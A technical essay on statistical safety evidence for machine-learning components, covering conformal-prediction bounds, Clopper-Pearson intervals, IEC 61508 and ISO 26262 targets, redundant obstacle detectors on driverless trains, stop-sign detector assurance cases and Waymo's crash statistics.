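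*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds the probability of failure for any robot that an engineer can simulate. The bound assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly, but the paper also shows how to adjust it for a mismatch. If the true failure probability could be higher than the simulated one by 0.01, the bound rises by 0.01. A target of 10⁻⁴ can therefore be met only if the mismatch is less than 10⁻⁴.

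Both papers connect their bounds to conformal prediction. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that this connection is an error. ("Training-conditional" is an older name for calibration-conditional.) They say that both papers, along with a 2024 paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal that relies on Lin and Bansal's framework, misread a guarantee about a prediction set as a bound on the probability of an unsafe run.

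### Two runs and an empty promise

The example has only two calibration runs. An unsafe run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0. With α = 2/3, the threshold is the lower of the two scores. If at least one run is safe, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set for the next run is {safe}. If both are unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the set is {safe, unsafe}, which contains every possible outcome.

The conformal guarantee here is that coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability at least ε². For ε = 0.5, the set should cover at least half of future runs with 25% confidence. Suppose the controller is in fact unsafe in 60% of runs.

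| Calibration runs | Probability | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 16% | safe | 40% |
| One safe, one unsafe | 48% | safe | 40% |
| Both unsafe | 36% | safe, unsafe | 100% |

Coverage reaches 50% only in the last row, where the set contains every outcome. The guarantee holds only because that row has a probability of 36%. An engineer who sees one safe and one unsafe run gets the set "safe" and might report with 25% confidence that at most half of all runs are unsafe. For this controller, that report is false whenever the set is "safe". Coppola and Mazo conclude that the method cannot provide a valid confidence interval for the probability of an unsafe run.

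That conclusion is too strong. At 25% confidence, a procedure may be wrong up to 75% of the time, and this one is wrong 64% of the time. Suppose the engineer bounds the probability of an unsafe run at 50% when the set is "safe" and at 100% when it contains everything. If the true probability b is at most ε, the bound always holds. If b is greater than ε, the bound holds with probability b², which is more than the promised ε². The uninformative set then works as a refusal to certify, like a reactor simulation whose limit is above 2,200°F.

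The procedure works because the engineer chose α before the runs, and α determines how many unsafe runs the test allows. Lin and Bansal chose α after counting them, and the objection is stronger in their case.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

For a fixed system, Coppola and Mazo recommend standard confidence intervals for a proportion. Their example is a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of n independent runs were unsafe. For each possible failure probability q, the engineer calculates the chance of seeing k or fewer unsafe runs, and rules out q if that chance is below δ. The upper bound is the highest q that remains, which is the solution of

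Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k.

This is the reactor engineers' formula for k exceedances, solved for the error rate instead of the number of runs. With two runs and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is 77.6% if both runs are safe, 97.5% if one is unsafe and 100% if both are unsafe. These bounds are nearly useless because two runs provide so little evidence.

The engineer may look at the count before calculating the bound because the bound rises with the count. If a controller is unsafe in 80% of runs, only one of the three bounds, 77.6%, is too low, and the engineer reports it only if both runs are safe, which has a probability of 4%. In general, the bound is too low only when the count is at or below some cut-off, and the formula keeps the chance of such a low count below δ. Vincent and colleagues note that no method without added randomness can improve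 on this bound.

### The same number from a disputed proof

Lin and Bansal's proof sets α = (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of unsafe runs already counted. The rank of the threshold is then (n + 1)(1 − α) = n − k, so the threshold is the highest score among the safe runs. Coverage therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. The chance that coverage falls below 1 − ε is the Clopper-Pearson sum with ε in place of q, so the two methods give the same bound for every n, k and δ. For 731 unsafe runs out of 3,684,118, that bound is 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ at 90% confidence. Lin and Bansal usually use a doubt of 10⁻¹⁶, which raises the bound only to about 2.65 × 10⁻⁴.

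The dispute is therefore about the justification rather than the arithmetic. The conformal theorem requires α to be fixed before anyone sees the runs, and Coppola and Mazo are right that Lin and Bansal break this condition. The argument from the rising bounds supplies the missing justification without conformal prediction, and makes Dietrich and colleagues' correction for a late choice of α unnecessary. Vincent and colleagues prove their bound on the failure probability directly and mention conformal prediction only in a closing remark, so the bound does not depend on that remark.

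The missing justification does matter for the marginal version of the claim. Lin and Bansal also state that the probability of a safe run, averaged over calibration sets, is at least (n − k)/(n + 1). If an engineer plugs in the observed k and treats the result as a guarantee for this controller, two safe runs out of two would seem to guarantee that at most a third of runs are unsafe. With hundreds of unsafe runs, the resulting bound on the failure rate almost equals the observed rate, and the true rate exceeds it nearly half the time.

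None of the criticised groups seems to have published a reply. The claim appears unchanged in the note's listing at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Fifty attempts to overtake

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* came out nine months after Coppola and Mazo's note and does not cite it. The paper uses conformal prediction twice, and the two guarantees are about very different events.

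The task is to overtake a vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. A simple controller that ignores both vehicles crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 simulated runs. To prevent this, a learned safety filter estimates how safe the next state would be and takes over if the estimate, minus a margin, is zero or less. Conformal prediction sets the margin from 10,000 calibration states so that the filter overestimates safety by more than the margin at most α of the time.

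This guarantee does not limit crashes. With α = 0.06, five separately trained filters crashed or left the road in 2% to 22% of runs, and the worst filter had the largest margin. The paper attributes this to the filter taking over too early, in situations that were rare in its safe controller's training. Lowering α did not steadily reduce accidents either, though 50 runs are too few to show a clear trend.

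For the second guarantee, which is about accidents, the researchers run the finished system on n fresh starting states, count k unsafe runs and set α = (k + 1)/(n + 1), as Lin and Bansal did. They then assign a Beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1 to the probability of a safe run. But a finished controller, like the Sizewell software, has one fixed failure probability, so a distribution for it requires a prior. A uniform prior would give parameters n − k + 1 and k + 1 instead. Still, the fifth percentile of the paper's distribution is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence.

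A combination of all five filters had two unsafe runs out of 50, which gives a bound of 12.1% at 95% confidence. If each run counts as a demand, that misses even SIL 1, whose limit is 10%. The best single filter had one unsafe run and a bound of 9.1%, which would meet that limit if the filter had been chosen in advance rather than picked as the best of five after seeing the results. Vincent and colleagues show that the lowest of m such bounds, each at confidence 1 − δ, is guaranteed to hold only with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is 77% here. To keep 95% confidence overall, each filter needs a bound at about 99% confidence, which raises the best one to 12.5%.

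### Naming the event

Before comparing a bound with an integrity target, an engineer should write down the event whose probability it limits. The events for the guarantees in these examples are as follows.

| Guarantee | Event that it bounds | What a safety target also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The correct label is missing from the set | A safe response to large sets, and a judgement of which errors are dangerous |
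| Enlarged obstacle boxes | A box fails to contain its obstacle somewhere in a new environment | A robot that stays outside the boxes and can still move |
| Margin of a safety filter | The filter overestimates safety by more than the margin | Evidence that the system avoids accidents when the filter takes over |
| Count of unsafe runs | A simulated run from a random starting state is unsafe | A simulator and starting states that match real operation |

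Only the last event resembles a dangerous failure on demand, but its bound applies to the starting states the engineer chose to sample. A controller that is safe when started from 99.979% of those states may encounter the unsafe ones more than 0.021% of the time on the road.

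## Obstacle detection on a driverless train: from errors per image to hazards per hour

Converting a failure probability per trial into a rate per hour requires knowing how many trials occur in an hour of operation. For a camera monitoring a railway track, that number could be 36,000 if each image counts as a trial, or less than one if each obstacle does. The choice changes both the target for each trial and the practical ways of gathering evidence.

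Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks behind platform doors. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) study unstaffed freight trains on open lines, where a car may be standing on a level crossing. They limit the study to speeds up to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is there. Its tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. They consider SIL 3 strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

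### Six detectors and two layers of voting

The design has three modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera and processor. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. A second voter stops the train unless all three modules report a clear track, so an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

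Published error rates for both kinds of channel were no lower than 2%. Gleirscher and colleagues use 4% in their main example and assume that an obstacle, or a stretch of unusable images, occurs twice a day:

- both channels of one module miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- all three modules miss: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- hazard rate: (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The result is about 290 times better than the target. A single module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over a thousand times too high. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) corrects the original paper's figure of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The model also includes faults in the sensors, wiring and voters, but they barely change the result for a module, which is essentially the product of the two channel error rates.

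The final voter deserves more attention because all three modules depend on it. Peleska and colleagues assume that its makers work to SIL 4, which allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. This limit is about 30 times the rate calculated for the six channels, so the voter could easily account for most of the risk, although the train would still meet its target.

### Demands and hours

The last line of the calculation combines two models of failure. In a Bernoulli process, a system faces separate demands and fails each one with the same probability, the pfd, regardless of earlier outcomes. This model does not include time. In a Poisson process, failures occur at random moments at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and there are no separate trials.

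*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on how these models fit the standard, equates λ with the dangerous failures per hour for which IEC 61508 sets limits. A pfd gives such a rate only in combination with a description of how demands arrive. If there are d demands per hour on average, then

hazard rate = d × pfd.

This holds for the average rate however irregularly the demands arrive, as long as the pfd does not depend on their timing. If the demands also form a Poisson process and fail independently, so do the failures. The chance of T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT), and setting it equal to the doubt δ gives

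T = ln(1/δ) / λ.

This is the hourly version of the formula for failure-free runs. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours.

IEC 61508 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year, where the two scales agree. At that rate, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is roughly the limit of SIL 4 on both scales. But the freight train meets an obstacle 730 times a year, so the same pfd gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. An engineer who measures failures per obstacle and looks up the result in the low-demand column would overstate the SIL by three levels.

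The boundary also affects what an engineer may claim. The standard accepts no claim below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a function that acts once in 100 hours, a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour means a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶. The standard allows the hourly claim, but the evidence must support a pfd ten times lower than the limit for a low-demand function.

The low-demand figure (pfd) can also mislead. IEC 61508 defines it as an average unavailability. In the chapter on the two models, this means the share of time when the function cannot respond. On that reading, software that always responds, but wrongly in 4% of cases, would have a pfd of zero. The reading is strict, since a note to the definition also counts failures caused by the demand itself. Still, anyone who converts test results into a SIL should state that the pfd covers wrong responses as well as missing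 ones.

### Why images are a poor unit

In 2020, Lohn converted errors per image into failures per hour for image classifiers. At ten images a second, even the most lenient aviation failure rate, one in 1,000 hours, requires an accuracy of 0.99999997. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time were wrong more than once in 100 images, even when allowed five guesses per image. They could have met that rate only by classifying less than one image every ten hours. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem rather than a testing problem.

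Classifiers have improved since then. The calculation is also too strict because it counts every wrong label as a dangerous failure, even though the train gets another image a tenth of a second later.

At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images, so a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour permits an error rate of 2.8 in 10 trillion per image. Even if every image were an independent trial, 95% confidence would require 10.8 trillion images without an error. That is again 300 million hours of footage, or about 34,000 years. Dividing each hour into more trials does not reduce the footage required, because the target per trial becomes stricter in the same proportion.

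The images are not independent, however. A train standing at a signal records 36,000 nearly identical pictures in an hour, and a detector that gets one right will probably get them all right. Suppose that each obstacle appears in m images and that the results for any two of those images have a correlation of ρ (rho). For estimating the error rate, n images are then worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

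independent ones. With 100 images per obstacle and a correlation of 0.5, each obstacle provides about as much information as two independent images. If the correlation is 1, the other 99 images add nothing.

Gleirscher and colleagues multiply by obstacles per hour, which avoids the factor of 36,000, but their channel error rate is still per image. Peleska and colleagues state this rate per processing cycle, with ten cycles a second. The calculation assumes the train takes only one picture of each obstacle.

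Suppose an obstacle is in view for ten seconds, which gives 100 images, and a channel misses it in 4% of images. Assume first that the images are independent. If one detection is enough to stop the train, the chance of missing the obstacle is 0.04¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. If a single missed image is enough to cause an accident, the chance of failure is 98%. The chance of failure is 4% only if the channel either detects the obstacle in all 100 images or misses it in all of them. That may be a sensible cautious assumption, but only if the 4% comes from images taken far enough away for the train to stop.

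### Counting encounters

An encounter is a better unit than an image. It begins when an obstacle on the track could first be seen and ends when the train can no longer stop in time. The system fails if it has not raised the alarm by then. Each encounter counts as one trial, however many images the camera takes.

The table gives the pfd each unit requires and the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence. The last column uses the freight train's more lenient target.

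| Trial | pfd for 10⁻⁸ per hour | Failure-free trials for 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free trials for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter once a year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,000 | 3,400 |
| Encounter once in 100 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 300,000 |
| Encounter twice a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| Image, ten a second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 10.8 trillion | 1.08 trillion |

Every row amounts to the same number of hours in ordinary service. At one encounter per 100 hours, for example, three million encounters would take 300 million hours. Staging the encounters saves time. If each staged encounter takes five minutes, three million would take one train 28 years of continuous running, or 100 trains about three and a half months, which would be expensive but conceivable.

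The engineer needs the encounter rate because any percentage error in it produces the same percentage error in the hazard rate. Cameras on trains with drivers could measure it without controlling the trains. If they recorded 20 obstacles in 2,000 hours, the best estimate would be one per 100 hours, and the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 45% higher. If the engineer multiplies this bound by a 95% upper bound on the pfd, the guaranteed confidence in the product is only 90%, so each bound should have 97.5% confidence to guarantee 95% for the product.

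The hazard rate also depends on the route. A line with many level crossings may have ten times as many encounters as a fenced one, and the same detector would then have ten times the hazard rate.

The staged encounters must also resemble the real ones. If no kind of encounter is more than r times as common in service as in the tests, the pfd in service is at most r times the pfd in the tests. For example, if people lying on the track at night are ten times as common in service as in the tests, r is at least 10, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁵ or worse. This argument gives no bound for a kind of encounter that the tests leave out.

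Staging encounters in simulation would be much cheaper, but recent experience is discouraging. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a project that built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project found suitable checks for many of the known problems with machine learning. It could not show that it had dealt sufficiently with the gap between synthetic and real data, or with unreliable behaviour in corner cases. A programme of simulated encounters would depend on resolving both problems.

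### Measuring one channel

The simplest way to measure a neural channel is to show it labelled images and count the mistakes. Near an error rate p, the number of images needed to estimate it within a margin w is about

z² p(1 − p) / w²,

where z is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. With p = 0.04 and w = 0.001 this gives 367,000, close to the 370,000 that Peleska and colleagues quote. Their objection to this test is that nobody can tell whether the images have exercised all the ways in which the network may go wrong.

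The method therefore divides the images into classes. Within a class, one can change one image gradually into another without changing the network's output. A test then draws random images until every known class has turned up. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who keeps buying packets until the set is complete.

No public dataset of railway obstacles existed at the time, so the researchers tested the class-finding step on handwritten digits and invented the figures for the train. They assumed ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at a time, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination had three classes of missed obstacle, for a total of 165, and there were also 165 classes of false alarm.

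Obstacles were missed in 2% of all images. Half of the invented images contained an obstacle, so 4% of obstacles were missed, the figure used in the hazard calculation. It would take 52,617 images on average to see every class, and batches of 90,000 were always enough in the simulations. Five batches, or 450,000 images, gave 99.9% confidence that obstacles were missed in less than 2.1% of images.

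The 450,000 images would have to be independent. At ten images a second, they amount to 12.5 hours of footage, in which the freight train would meet about one obstacle. Peleska and colleagues expect to reach the required number by altering existing images, but a thousand altered images of the same fallen tree would still provide evidence mostly about that tree.

The tests also limit how common an undiscovered class of misses could be. In the simulations, batches failed to include a class only when it was as rare as one image in 100,000. The ordinary sample-size formula gives a similar result. If such a class existed, the chance of not seeing it in 450,000 images would be 1.1%. Peleska and colleagues consider a class that rare negligible, and it is for one channel that already misses 4% of obstacles.

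This precision adds little to the final result. About 3,700 images would be enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point instead of a tenth of a point. If the channels fail independently, the hazard rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour if each channel missed 5% of obstacles and 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ if each missed 10%. Both rates are within the target.

### When the channels miss the same obstacle

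Independence therefore carries nearly the whole argument. The next table keeps the 4% error rate and changes only what the channels have in common.

| Dependence between channels | Share of encounters missed | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All six independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The two channels in each module always miss together | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The three modules always miss together | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
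| All six always miss together | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

Only the first row meets the target of 10⁻⁷, and even slight dependence between the modules can push the system over it. With two encounters a day, the system may miss at most 1.2 per million encounters. If the other two modules share one in 1,300 of a module's misses, those shared misses use up the whole allowance.

Channels can be dependent without influencing one another, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, such as a grey object on grey stones at dusk, and that each channel misses half of those. In the other 99%, each channel misses about 3.5%, so its overall error rate is still 4%. If the channels fail independently within each group, all six miss one in 64 of the hard encounters, which gives a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target. The system would meet the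 target only if fewer than about one in 13,000 encounters were hard.

The undiscovered class is no longer negligible here. If one encounter in 100,000 involves something that no channel has learned to recognise, these encounters alone contribute 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, eight times the tolerable rate.

To address common causes of failure, Gleirscher and colleagues give the channels separate cameras, processors and power supplies. In fog or heavy snow, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have lost all shape or turned into noise, and the train then stops. This covers conditions that blind the cameras, but not an object that is hard to make out in a clear image.

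They propose a statistical test for the remaining dependence. An explanation method identifies the pixels that determined each channel's answer, and they use a chi-squared test, a standard test for association, to check whether the two sets of pixels are independent. They argue that if the pixel sets are independent, the misses are too.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The test could reject a good pair of detectors, because both should respond to the pixels that show the obstacle. It could also accept a pair that rely on different pixels but still miss the same dark object. Even if a sample shows no association, a very slight one may exist, and that would be enough to invalidate the result.

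A more direct test would be to run all six channels on the same encounters and count how often they all miss. With no joint misses in 450,000 independent encounters, the 95% upper bound would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about five times the target of 10⁻⁷. Meeting the target would take the 2.5 million encounters in the earlier table. Assuming that the channels miss independently avoids this testing, so the assumption should need comparably strong evidence.

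Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only against random hardware faults. A network's blind spots are systematic failures, and Peleska and colleagues accept that the railway standards alone cannot support certification. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform inadequately even when nothing is broken, and on that basis call the design certifiable today. That seems premature while the main evidence for independence is a test on pixels. In 2025 Zeller and Schnitzer still found that existing railway standards did not cover the development and assurance of machine-learning models.

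This kind of redundancy also increases false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. In the invented data, each channel raises a false alarm on 4% of images of clear track. Six independent channels would raise at least one on 22% of these images, or about twice a second. A usable system would have to combine several images before braking, which is another reason to test whole encounters.

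Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a two-out-of-three vote, so that a false alarm from one channel could no longer stop the train. But two channels that miss an obstacle could then outvote the third. At the present miss rate of 4% per channel, the hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target, each channel could miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles, again assuming that the channels miss them independently.

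## Road vehicles: what ASIL D would ask of a learned component

The designers of the driverless freight train had a target of 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour for their obstacle detector. ISO 26262 lists a similar figure, 10⁻⁸ per hour, for ASIL D, the level for hazards such as losing the brakes on all four wheels. That figure does not apply to a detector's mistakes, so converting a detector's error rate from encounters to hours, as for the train, would not make the two comparable. People also often confuse the 10⁻⁸ with two other numbers from the road standards.

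### Three numbers for one level

The 10⁻⁸ target comes from part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware. It limits how often random hardware faults may violate a safety goal, measured per hour of operation and averaged over the vehicle's life. A detector could run on hardware that meets this target and still miss one pedestrian in ten. ASIL A has no such target, although people often quote 10⁻⁶ for it.

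ISO 26262 also lets designers split an ASIL D requirement between two components, each developed to ASIL B. The standard then prescribes less rigour for each component, but the hardware target stays at 10⁻⁸. The two components must be independent, and independence was the weak point of the train's six channels.

Part 8 of the standard contains the second number. It applies to a component that a carmaker wants to reuse because it has worked well in earlier vehicles, a route called "proven in use". Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from a chip maker, explains the formula for the hours of service required:

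t = MTTF × χ² / 2.

MTTF, the mean time to failure the carmaker wants to demonstrate, is one divided by the failure rate. The value of χ² comes from a chi-squared table for the chosen confidence and 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, where f is the number of failures seen. With no failures, the formula reduces to the one used for the train, ln(1/δ)/λ. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 12 million failure-free hours instead of the 30 million at 95%.

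For ASIL D, the limit is 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour, ten times stricter than the hardware target. Demonstrating this with 70% confidence requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would take three years to reach that total. A single incident would raise the requirement to about 2.4 billion hours. But the 70% confidence level makes the test fairly lenient, since a component with twice the permitted incident rate still has a 9% chance of passing without an incident.

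Analog Devices points out that the automotive version of this route covers systematic failures as well as random ones. A network's mistakes would therefore count, but only if the manufacturer hears about them. If a detector misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the miss may go unreported. Retraining the network during those three years could also invalidate the record.

The third number belongs to ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working network mistaking a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow. Developers choose an acceptance criterion, the amount of risk that is tolerable, and derive from it a validation target, the amount of testing that would show the vehicle meets the criterion. The standard does not set a rate for ASIL D or any other level.

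| Number | What it counts | Value for ASIL D | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware target (ISO 26262, part 5) | Violations of a safety goal by random hardware faults | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Calculation from the failure rates of parts |
| Proven in use (ISO 26262, part 8) | Reported incidents, whatever their cause, that could violate a safety goal | Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1.2 billion hours without an incident, for 70% confidence |
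| Validation target (ISO 21448) | Hazardous behaviour when nothing is broken | None fixed | Tests or driving, in an amount that the developer derives |

A bound on a detector's miss rate can support a validation target, but it cannot show that the detector "meets ASIL D", because the ASIL determines how rigorously the developer must build and check the system.

### From a death rate to a number of pedestrians

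ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles but doesn't supply the missing rate. Developers have to derive the AI system's requirements from the vehicle's requirements and defend them in an assurance argument like the safety case for Sizewell B.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing them to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This figure applies to the whole vehicle. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

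A designer could use this figure to derive an allowable miss rate for a pedestrian detector. Suppose that missed pedestrians may account for a tenth of the allowance, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. (This equals the ASIL D hardware target only by coincidence.) Suppose also that someone steps into the car's path once in ten hours of city driving, and that one miss in ten is fatal because the other pedestrians jump clear or survive. The detector may then miss 10⁻⁷ pedestrians per hour, or one encounter in a million.

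Showing this at 95% confidence takes 3.0 million encounters without a miss, by the sample-size formula from the reactor case. In ordinary driving, that would take 30 million hours. The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. If half of all misses were fatal, the detector could miss only one pedestrian in five million, and the test would need 15 million encounters.

### Stop signs, wrong labels and the French border

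Even three million flawless encounters would be enough only if the test data were labelled correctly and the car never left the test conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes putting a number on mislabelling and another on driving outside the test conditions, and adding both to the test result.

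Like Bloomfield and his co-workers, they hold that software with systematic faults can have a failure probability. They also require developers to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, because software could meet a lenient target with avoidable faults still in place.

The example component decides whether an image shows a stop sign. The dangerous event is a missed sign without any warning that the answer may be wrong. The probability of this event must be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. If the test set has 100,000 images of stop signs, the component passes with fewer than 149 such misses. A component exactly at the 0.002 limit would miss about 200, but the threshold is set lower to give the required confidence.

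The component's intended scope is public streets in Germany, but a car may cross into France or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on all of it. They suppose that fleet data and expert judgement put such use at 0.05% (0.0005). This uses a quarter of the target and leaves about 0.0015 for misses within the scope.

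Wrong labels can hide misses. If the person labelling the images overlooks a sign half covered by a branch, the image never enters a test set of stop signs, and the component may well have missed the sign too. The cautious assumption is that every wrong label hides a miss. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, they account for half the target miss rate before testing starts, and the component must have fewer than 64 misses instead of 149, even if it is used only in Germany.

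Two kinds of safeguard reduce the risk. A monitor that estimates uncertainty can warn the car about some of the misses. In the example it catches 85 out of about 200, enough to conclude with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least 30% of misses. The car can also use GPS to detect when it has left Germany, and driving outside Germany accounts for half of the out-of-scope use.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster on the same method, put everything into one line. With shorter symbols, the probability of a miss without a warning is at most

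m(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g) + w(1 − s).

The test's upper bound on the miss rate is m, s is the share of use outside the scope, and w is the share of wrong labels. The share of misses that the monitor catches is d, and g is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects. The next table shows how high m may be, according to the 2022 paper, as each term is added to the calculation.

| Terms included | Highest m with correct labels | Highest m with 0.1% wrong labels |
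|---|---|---|
| Test misses only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also warnings from the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The poster's formula is stricter than the paper's because it assumes the monitor catches none of the misses hidden by wrong labels. This assumption lowers the last figure in the table from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. The stricter formula seems right, since nobody can measure how well a monitor works on misses that the test doesn't reveal.

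The paper also handles the monitor in a more roundabout way than necessary. It bounds the miss rate and the monitor's success rate separately, then combines them. An engineer could instead count the misses that came without a warning, since only those are dangerous. If the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, the combined calculation allows about 161 misses in 100,000 images, while the direct count allows about 184. The direct count also needs one confidence statement instead of two.

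A target of 0.002 is far less strict than the rates in the road standards. If a car passes five stop signs an hour and the component judges each one once, the target allows it to miss one without warning every 100 hours. Kläs and colleagues expect the rest of the system to prevent most of these misses from becoming hazards, for example by combining several sources of information. To reach 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour, the rest of the system would have to catch all but one in a million of these misses.

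### The same sum at one in a million

The pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most one encounter in a million. At this level, the terms for label errors and out-of-scope use dominate, because a larger test doesn't reduce them. Whatever the test result, a label error rate of 0.1% would be 1,000 times the whole target, and a 0.05% rate of out-of-scope use would be 500 times the target.

If the designer reserves a fifth of the target for wrong labels and another fifth for use outside the scope, three-fifths, or 6 × 10⁻⁷, remains for the detector's misses. Showing at 95% confidence that the detector stays within that share takes 5.0 million encounters without a miss. Showing that wrong labels stay within their fifth would take three times as many checks, with 15 million labels audited against a source more reliable than the original annotators and no errors found.

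Staging the encounters avoids most of the labelling problem, because the engineers know where they put the dummy. But a dummy on a rail may be easier or harder to recognise than a child running after a ball, so the test may not represent real traffic.

The allowance for use outside the scope is the hardest to defend. It permits one encounter in five million, and driverless cars sometimes leave their scope. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error sent a driverless taxi that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. The taxi stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

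Four vehicles passed safely, which suggests that treating all use outside the scope as failure is too pessimistic. But a less pessimistic figure would need evidence about situations that nobody planned for. Kläs and colleagues recommend using advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs but doubt that the calculation should rely on them, because there is no representative sample of such inputs for testing. The effect of a GPS check, by contrast, can be estimated from fleet data.

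### What 271 million miles support

A company could drive the whole car and count deaths instead of adding up component failures. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

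Ten years later, a commercial fleet has reached that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its fleet covered about 17 million miles a month in the first half of that year, so it would have passed 275 million in July.

Deaths occurred during those miles. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a second death, in Dallas in August 2026, and there may have been others.

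Supporting RAND's claim takes 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, and about 578 million with two. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

In both cases another vehicle seems to have started the chain of events. A comparison with human drivers should still count every crash on both sides, whoever was at fault. But the cause matters a great deal in an argument about a safety function, because a crash that the function could not have prevented is not one of its failures.

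The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate. This comparison ignores uncertainty in the human rate, and the count leaves out crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report.

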